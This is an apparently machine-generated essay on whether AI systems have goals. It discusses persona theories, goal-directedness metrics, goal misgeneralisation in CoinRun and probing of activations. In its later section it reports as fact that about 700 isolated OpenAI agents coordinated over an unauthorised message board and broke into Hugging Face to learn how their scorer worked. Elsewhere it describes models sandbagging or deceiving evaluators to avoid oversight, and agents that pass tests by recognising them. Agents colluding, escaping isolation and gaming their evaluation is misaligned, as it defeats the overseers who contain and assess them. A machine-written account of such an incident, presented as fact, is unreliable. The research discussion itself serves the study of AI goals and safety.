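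Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for a model's goal. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. Machinery that could pursue any goal would also have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, which would take up capacity.

This is a good argument against the idea of a slot that accepts any goal, but a system can have a goal without such a slot. A chess robot can ignore the grain of the wooden board, which might matter for some other goal, and still find a winning move that nobody has seen before. Critics of the essay also objected to the step from "not fundamental" to "not real". There is no exact number of splitting atoms at which a reaction becomes a nuclear explosion, but "explosion" is still a very good description of what happens. If a system's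 habits all push towards the same outcome and keep doing so in new situations, we can use the goal to predict behavior that we couldn't predict from a list of the habits.

Habits explain some other cases better than goals do. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model correctly concluded "yes" in its intermediate reasoning. It then began its answer with "No" and called the equation incorrect, before calling it correct and apologising. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Two competing habits predict this reply, whereas a single goal of answering correctly or of misleading the user does not.

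Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and in its natural surroundings small black dots are usually flies. Evolution would have rewarded "catch flies" and "catch black dots" equally, so Fodor asked which the frog is aiming at. He thought that natural selection couldn't determine the answer and concluded that this was a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope, following Rosenberg, reply that the frog has no precise inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than instilling a precise goal, and they think the same is true of AI training.

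The reply works for frogs because most of the dots they see are flies. It is less reassuring about the server agent, which may have to choose between the bill and the user's approval. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that they can't say which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Belrose later explained that their case against the counting argument for scheming doesn't depend on this view of goals. They argued against goal realism to rule out one defense of the counting argument.

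### A character that the model plays

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. The network continues a text as some character would, and words such as "wants" and "believes" apply to the character. In their example, a model playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never had to settle on one at the start the way an honest human player would.

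Other philosophers ask what it would take for the model itself to have an aim in conversation. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people converse for reasons, such as asking a question because they want to know something and think the listener may know it. He asks whether a model's replies are also actions done for reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model can't plausibly have the intentions its outputs would need to have literal meanings. A role-play theorist can agree that the network has no such intentions and still use the character's aims to predict the next line.

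Describing a chatbot's behavior as role-play works well when it threatens a user who told it to play a villain, because the user asked for the threats. The description works less well for an agent that can send email or move money. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that a user who is tricked into sending real money loses it even if the system was only playing a swindler.

### Four systems

The accounts lead to different conclusions about whether simple systems have goals. The lookup table below contains a chess engine's move for every possible position and does no calculation of its own.

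| System | Best interpretation | Internal state | Habits | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A goal, but the switching rule predicts just as well | Aims at the set temperature, in Chalmers's broad sense | One habit | Does not apply |
| Chess engine | Aims to win | Its score for positions drives the search | "Aims to win" sums up its moves | Does not apply |
| Lookup table | Same goal as the engine, if only behaviour counts | No state represents winning | Nothing but habits | Does not apply |
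| Chatbot playing a villain | The villain's aims explain its lines, and the user's request explains the villain | Depends on which states drive the output | Habits that the prompt activates | The villain has the aims |

The lookup table example adapts an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. He denied that such a machine would be intelligent, however sensible its answers. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build the full table. Chess programs use stored tables for endings with seven or fewer pieces, but these record the result of each position, not the move an engine would play.

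For an opponent, the table effectively has the same goal as the engine. But a programmer can change the engine's play everywhere by changing the sign of its score, while changing the table's goal means replacing the entry for nearly every position. The representational view is therefore right that a system's internal workings matter even when they make no difference to its present behaviour, because they determine how the system can change.

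It is also unclear whether the villain's goal belongs to the network, the character, or the whole agent. Suppose the villain plans to ruin a business rival, and the program around the model lets it send email. The network has the same weights whether it plays this villain or a loyal butler, so ruining the rival isn't a lasting goal of the network. The character has the goal but can't act on it without the network and the program. The whole agent, including its prompt and tools, sends the damaging email. An operator can make the agent less dangerous by removing the email tool, even though the villain stays the same. A user can also replace the villain by changing the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

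### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed the role-play idea into a theory about chatbots such as Claude. They cite Shanahan and colleagues, among others, as earlier sources of the idea. They use "persona" to mean a character that a language model can simulate, with its own traits, beliefs and aims.

One of the theory's two main claims concerns pre-training, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. To continue a story in which Linda wants a job reference from a colleague who secretly wants the same job, the network has to model what both characters want. Marks and colleagues claim that pre-training therefore teaches a network to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

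The other claim concerns post-training, in which developers turn the network into a product by training it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines the network's model of the Assistant, and users then interact mainly with that character. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves.

They compare post-training to weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. Each training example favours the personas that would have given that response:

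p(persona | response) ∝ p(response | persona) × p(persona)

For example, suppose the network starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is earnest and 10% that it is sarcastic. An earnest character would give a certain rude reply 1% of the time, and a sarcastic one 20%. Updating on that reply by Bayes' rule multiplies each persona's probability by its chance of giving the reply, which yields 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for earnest and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for sarcastic. The probability of "sarcastic" therefore rises to 0.02 / 0.029, or about 69%. Real training adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent and doesn't perform this calculation. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates probabilities in this way.

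The result is a range of possible Assistants rather than a single consistent one, and the conversation so far can make some of them more likely. Under the theory, post-training can also teach new skills, such as the format for calling a tool, and the network can play the Assistant badly or drop the character.

### The evidence for shared personas

Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running vending machines, wrote that it would deliver a customer's order in person and that it was wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely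 implausible that training had rewarded it. They think the network filled in a secret goal that a fictional AI might have.

More direct evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active both when the model faced an ethical dilemma and on stories about characters facing one. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active both when the model failed to reveal something it knew and on stories about people who hide their feelings. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a feature for panic that was active both on descriptions of panicking people and when someone threatened to shut the model down.

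Some of these features affect behaviour. When researchers artificially activated features for flattery, secrecy or sarcasm in Claude 3 Sonnet, the Assistant showed those traits. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters.

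This is good evidence that networks reuse what they learned about characters, but weaker evidence about goals, for the reason Chalmers gives. Researchers can't tell from an active "panic" feature whether the Assistant is panicking, expects the user to panic or is merely writing about panic. Marks and colleagues also caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will mostly find the reused ones. Studies have also found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

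### Whether anything beyond the character has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their theory is. If the Assistant's traits explain everything the product does, developers only have to make sure the Assistant has good intentions, but that isn't enough if something else in the network has aims of its own.

They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Another human-like persona could also be playing the Assistant, or the network could be writing a story in which a helpful Assistant later turns bad without having planned to.

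A model might also pursue a goal through a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch personas when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that goal.

A network that switches between characters could mislead people even if none of the characters lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, so a researcher who looked only at the characters' intentions would find nothing wrong, even though the user would still be misled.

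One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that it isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a simple dice problem, and if it landed tails, the model would help someone poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The results were similar across 50 variants of the message, while the version of the model without post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

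So post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. An alien agent might have controlled how the coin landed, but it's also possible that other characters picked up the Assistant's traits, or that the network learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations don't strongly favour any of these views. They add that post-trained models usually continue text outside dialogues much as they did before post-training, which counts against the strongest version of the alien agent view.

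Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the character might explain nearly all of a model's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the network already has, and adapting an existing persona may be easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks can learn goal-directed behaviour with no human examples, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go have shown. They expect that much heavier post-training could produce aims outside any persona. They hadn't noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they don't report a measurement.

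Critics who discussed the theory online raised a more basic objection, that it could be made to fit opposite results. The theory explains that training a model to write insecure code can make it express malicious aims elsewhere because malicious people are more likely to write such code. But if the model had stayed harmless, one critic argued, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. Marks replied that the code in that experiment looked deliberately bad, and that what matters is whether malice increased compared with the model before training. That is a reasonable defence of this example, but successful predictions made in advance would be much better evidence for the theory.

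The theory is also hard to refute when a model behaves unlike any person. Marks and colleagues attribute many such cases to a network trying and failing to play the Assistant, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a character state it wrongly. This may well explain miscounted letters and the confusion over 3 + 5. But unless someone specifies which mistakes a good simulation could not make, almost any behaviour can count as a bad performance. Other critics expect long training on tasks to reshape the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the original text, even if it developed from one. Knowledge of human characters would then become less and less useful for predicting its behaviour.

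### What would count as changing a goal

Suppose the server agent is directed at the lowest bill, and its developers want it to respect the user's wishes instead. According to an interpretationist, any method works if it makes "respects the user's wishes" the better explanation of the agent's whole policy, including cases where the two goals conflict. Blocking the shutdown command wouldn't be enough if the agent then looked for another way to turn the servers off.

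On the representational view, the developers have to change the state that drives the agent's actions. If the agent now asks before every shutdown but still has an internal state that pushes it towards the lowest bill, its goal hasn't changed, even if it passes every test. Goal reductionists wouldn't expect to find a single internal state to edit, so the developers would need to train better habits in many contexts. Success with servers might not carry over to, say, negotiations with suppliers.

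If an agent's aims belong to a character the network plays, developers who want to change those aims have to replace the character or change its traits. They also have to make the change last, since the network may still be able to play the old character and a new prompt might bring it back. If a mechanism outside the characters also selects what the agent does, they would have to change that mechanism too.

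The two accounts disagree less than this suggests. If the agent that passes every test still has an old internal state that would make it shut down servers against the user's wishes in some situation, that behaviour is part of its policy, and an interpretationist would also deny that its goal has fully changed. The accounts differ only if the old state would never affect the agent's actions on any input, in which case it does no harm unless later training revives it. For prediction and control, it is usually enough to count an outcome as a system's goal if the system keeps working towards it when circumstances change or someone blocks the usual route. Such a claim still needs evidence, from the system's behaviour or from inside the network, that it holds beyond the cases already seen.

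## Inferring goals from behaviour

Behaviour is usually the easiest evidence to collect about a model's goals, since even a customer without access to the weights can give the model tasks and record what it does. But the observer then has to show that the actions weren't just chance or habit, and that the model was pursuing one outcome rather than another that would have required the same actions.

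### Prediction gained over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

A utility function U describes the goal by assigning a value to each outcome. U alone doesn't predict what the agent will do, because agents with the same goal can be more or less competent. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies choose action a with probability

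p_β(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a'))

The same formula turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ p_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the actions the agent takes. If the agent makes several decisions, their terms add up. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

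Suppose an agent can press a green button, which is worth 1 point, or a red one, which is worth nothing, and it presses green 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives green a probability of 0.9. The score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.53 bits

An agent that presses the buttons at random scores 0 bits, and one that always presses green scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.28 bits. They interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten presses by an agent that presses green 90% of the time would provide 5.3 bits of evidence on average, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the goal-directed policy.

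Subtracting the random prediction means an agent gets no credit for an outcome it can't affect. But an agent that presses green only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a β of −2.2 predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently avoiding the points is no more likely to be an accident than consistently earning them. They note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

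The researchers tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent heads for a goal square and has to avoid a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the true goal fell because more policies would now do well, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. But when the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal the researchers had set.

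A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent has exactly the goal being tested. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about steps towards a goal. If the server agent can affect the user's approval only by changing the bill, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the bill as towards approval, even if approval is its only goal.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If "do exactly what it did" counts as a goal, any agent that never acts randomly is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. The outcomes have to be something beyond the actions themselves, such as whether the backups still exist.

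### Willingness and ability

An agent may do badly because it doesn't pursue a goal very hard or because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model with the best it could do given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

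In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a simulated set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. To find out how well a model could do, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower.

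A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain and scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its skill.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its measuring skill allowed.

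The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just one task. But the method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is as careless when it measures a single block as it is on a large task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

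They also measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could still have been strongly pursuing another goal. For example, a model that stopped after one measurement could have been pursuing brevity, if its developers had trained it to keep its output short.

### Three explanations of "always go left"

Both measures start with a proposed goal and test how well it fits. It would be more useful to infer the goal from behaviour, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine it. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the proof applies to any policy.

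They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Suppose it is "always go left". At least three agents would behave this way:

- A rational agent gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0, and picks the action with the highest value.
- An anti-rational agent gives left a value of −1 and right a value of 0, and picks the action with the lowest value.
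- A reflex agent gives every action a value of 0, and its planner outputs "left" whatever the values are.

The same construction works for any policy. The rational agent assigns a value of 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The anti-rational agent has the negatives of these values and minimises them, so it acts the same way. The reflex agent's planner contains the policy itself.

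Moving the goal can still rule out some explanations. With the goal at cell 2, the corridor agent goes left from cell 5. The goal is then moved to cell 9.

| Explanation | Goal at cell 2 | Goal at cell 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, values going left | left | left |
| Anti-rational, disvalues going left | left | left |
| Reflex, always goes left | left | left |
| Rational, values approaching the goal | left | right |
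| Anti-rational, disvalues approaching the goal | left | right |
| Reflex, steps towards the goal | left | right |

If the agent goes right when the goal is at cell 9, the explanations about going left are wrong. The three about the goal still fit the agent's behaviour, and no further experiment of this kind can distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the observer would learn nothing from further tests.

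This ambiguity does not matter for predicting an unchanged agent, because all three explanations give the same predictions. It matters when someone changes the agent or reuses its goal elsewhere. If an engineer replaced the planner with a rational one and kept the values, an agent that was already rational would still approach the goal, but one that had been anti-rational would start to avoid it.

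Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its values. Adding two minus signs lengthens a program only slightly. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest possible, because every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and this one contains almost nothing else. A realistic account of a person, one that describes their wishes and biases separately, would be longer.

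Ruling out anti-rational agents requires an assumption that doesn't come from observing the agent. The assumption is sensible, since nobody expects training to produce an agent that expertly picks the worst option by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people must share assumptions like this one, because people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and inferring the rest from data.

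The reflex explanation is harder to dismiss for AI systems, since Belrose and Pope argue that training produces many habits rather than a separate goal. Examining an agent's weights might reveal whether it has only stored responses, like the chess lookup table, but the proof is only about behaviour.

### The same goal with different beliefs

An agent's behaviour may not reveal what it believes, even to an observer who knows what the agent wants and that it is rational. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much this limits predictions of the agent's behaviour in new situations. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever works best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of the agent's actions in the situations where it was trained.

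Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit everything the AI has experienced but predict different results for patients on the second drug.

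| | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the other would choose A. An observer who had watched either AI in training couldn't tell which model it had.

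The observer can still put limits on the answer. In the example, 40% of patients had the fixed blood pressure before anyone gave them the second drug. B helped all of these patients and A helped half, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole group. The other 60% are unknown, because nobody has seen them at that blood pressure. At one extreme, A would help all of them and B none, and at the other extreme the reverse. B's advantage in the AI's model therefore lies between

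20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = +80 points

This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. But if 90% of the patients had already had that blood pressure, and B's known advantage was still 20 points, the range would be 10 to 30 points, and the observer could rule out A. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range further.

Bellot and colleagues prove that when an AI learns that something about its patients has changed, but not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision it might make. They also show that an AI's behaviour can never establish that it believes its decisions are unfair, meaning that a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group.

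The analysis can also allow for some uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the medical marker that doctors measure indicates health. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If nothing is known about how the AI's notion relates to the marker, the data place no limit on B's advantage.

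This is more useful than Arvan's argument that any evidence fits countless functions, because it gives a way to calculate how much we can infer from particular evidence. The limits may be too pessimistic, because they cover every world model that fits the data, including those that training was unlikely to produce. But the assumptions also make prediction easier, since an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, or whose model of its training environment is slightly wrong, is harder to predict than the one in the example.

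### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training can leave this kind of ambiguity in a real network. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

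The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of ability, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

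"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score on every training level, so the reward didn't favour either. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the tests, and doing so in more levels increased this further.

Calling the learned goal "go right" is an interpretation, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which would look the same. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues supported "go right" as an account of the part of the network that chooses actions. A different part, which estimates future reward during training, had learned to associate reward with a location. The agents also did not ignore the coin completely. Even those that had only ever seen it at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

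The researchers found similar behaviour in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape should matter. In another maze, an agent earned points for opening chests with keys. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

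Later work on CoinRun found ways to reduce the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result with standard training. But when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reported that a different training method produced an agent with the correct goal, even though the coin was always at the end of the original training levels. This agent continued to learn on the test levels, without reward information.

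These results show that the problem can be solved when someone knows which two goals to separate or can let the agent learn in the new setting. It is easy to think of moving the coin in CoinRun, but much harder to list everything that happened to accompany a good rating during a language model's training.

### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score such as MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

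One of their objections concerns goals that are out of reach. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, no route is better than any other, so its search looks just like random wandering. Because MEG would give any behaviour in that grid a score of zero, the score can't show whether the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal.

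Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help with such cases. But if the best achievable result is no better than a random one, Everitt and colleagues' formula becomes 0 / 0. The practical solution is to test the mouse in a grid where it can reach the cheese. This is harder with a goal such as gaining power over a government, because no responsible tester would make that achievable for an agent.

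Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely an observer should specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Such details can be added endlessly, and each creates a slightly different goal. Experiments can distinguish any two of these goals that lead to different choices, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. Nobody can run every such test, but an operator doesn't need to know everything about an agent's goal. A company worried about its backups only needs to know whether the agent would delete them to lower the bill.

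The most serious practical objection to MEG is that its formal model has only one agent, in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each may be reasoning about the other's reasoning. Game theory can represent this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment makes the calculation manageable, but the result may not apply once that mouse can adapt.

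These objections don't quite show that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder. Once an observer has chosen which goal and which outcomes to consider, the score no longer depends on the observer. Anyone who tests the button-pressing agent against the same utility function will get 0.53 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they acknowledge that a simulation may not keep up as people's uses of AI keep changing.

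### Whether language models have stable preferences

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used such comparisons to calculate utilities for many outcomes. They claim that language models develop coherent value systems during training, and that these are more than repeated training biases.

Coherence here means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can fit them. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, since two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cyclic. If a model produces far fewer cycles than this, utilities can at least roughly predict its choices.

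Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, were more sceptical of surveys that measure whether a model's values match those of a particular culture. They tested whether the results are stable when the survey's design changes, whether a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture's views. They found a good deal of instability and concluded that these surveys have significant limitations.

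Both findings could be correct. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C when they appear in one format and C, B, A in another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so the model's preferences look coherent in each format, but knowing one ranking doesn't let someone predict the other. *Utility Engineering* therefore gives some evidence that choices follow a pattern within a given kind of question. A developer needs to know whether an agent's pattern holds when the wording or setting changes, and showing that would take more evidence. The two papers also asked about different things, so instability on cultural surveys doesn't prove that preferences about other outcomes are equally unstable.

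Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. A model that treats two outcomes as equal still has to name one. If it always names the same one because of an accident of wording, the result will look like a stable preference. Asking the question with the options in both orders catches some of these cases, and offering "no preference" as an answer catches others.

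A model's survey answers may also differ from its actions. It may write that it would respect the user's wishes and then, as an agent, shut down the servers. Even actions that look good may be done for the wrong reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success in tests becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a misaligned goal may find it useful to appear helpful. It cites experiments in which models behaved deceptively or deliberately performed poorly during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. It therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

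Behaviour can still be evidence of an agent's goals. An agent that appears helpful only because it expects a reward may behave differently when it has no reason to expect one, and testers can try to create such situations. But an agent that recognises the test can defeat it by continuing to act helpful. The CoinRun agent couldn't have done this, because it had no way of noticing that someone had moved the coin to learn about its goal.

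### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

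The agents may have carried out the attack to steal the answers to their evaluation, or to find out how the program that scored them worked. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer.

The break-in is weak evidence for either explanation, because both aims could have led to it. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, which can help distinguish the two. For example, agents interested in scoring might ask how the scorer treats a submission, while agents trying to take the answers might plan to search for a file of solutions. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model may omit or misstate what led to an action. METR allows for some doubt when it says that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

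The case also illustrates the objections about granularity and about several agents. Learning how the scorer works and taking the answers could both be steps towards a higher score, so the agents may have had the same further aim under either explanation. The 700 agents also need not have shared one motive. METR wrote "mainly" in its conclusion, so some of them could still have been looking for answers.

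The distinction still matters for preventing another attack. Moving the answers somewhere safer would remove the reason to break in for agents that want the answers, but not for agents that want to understand the scorer.

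## Finding goals and plans inside a network

An agent's behaviour is often consistent with several possible goals. People who have the agent's weights can try to decide between these by examining the network. They rarely study individual weights, because a single weight means little on its own. Most methods work on groups of activations, which researchers read, alter, or pass to another model that describes them in words.

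### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. To predict whether the corridor agent will go left or right, it would compute a score for each direction and pick the higher. Researchers fit the probe's numbers on runs where they know the answer, then test the probe on new runs.

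An accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's activations, but the network may not use that information. Suppose the goal is in cell 9 in every run, and one activation equals the agent's position. A probe for "steps left to the goal" can subtract that activation from 9 and always be right, even if the network has no representation of distance. Moving the goal to cell 7 would reveal this, because with the agent at cell 5, the probe would still output 4 steps instead of the correct 2.

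The probe may also compute the answer itself, since a large enough probe could learn to solve a maze from a picture of it. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If that probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success is little evidence about the network.

Finding out whether the network uses the information takes an intervention. Let h be the activations and p the probe's numbers, so that the probe's score is h·p. The smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α is

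h' = h + p × (α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

For example, with h = (4, −1) and p = (1, 2), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. Adding 2p = (2, 4) to h gives (6, 3), which raises the score to 6 + 6 = 12. If this was the score for "right" and the agent now turns right, the edit has influenced its choice. But any large disturbance might change what a network does, so researchers also need to try edits of the same size in random directions.

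### The maze and the cheese

An early search for a goal inside a trained agent used a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in their work on goal misgeneralisation. The network has 3.5 million weights and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

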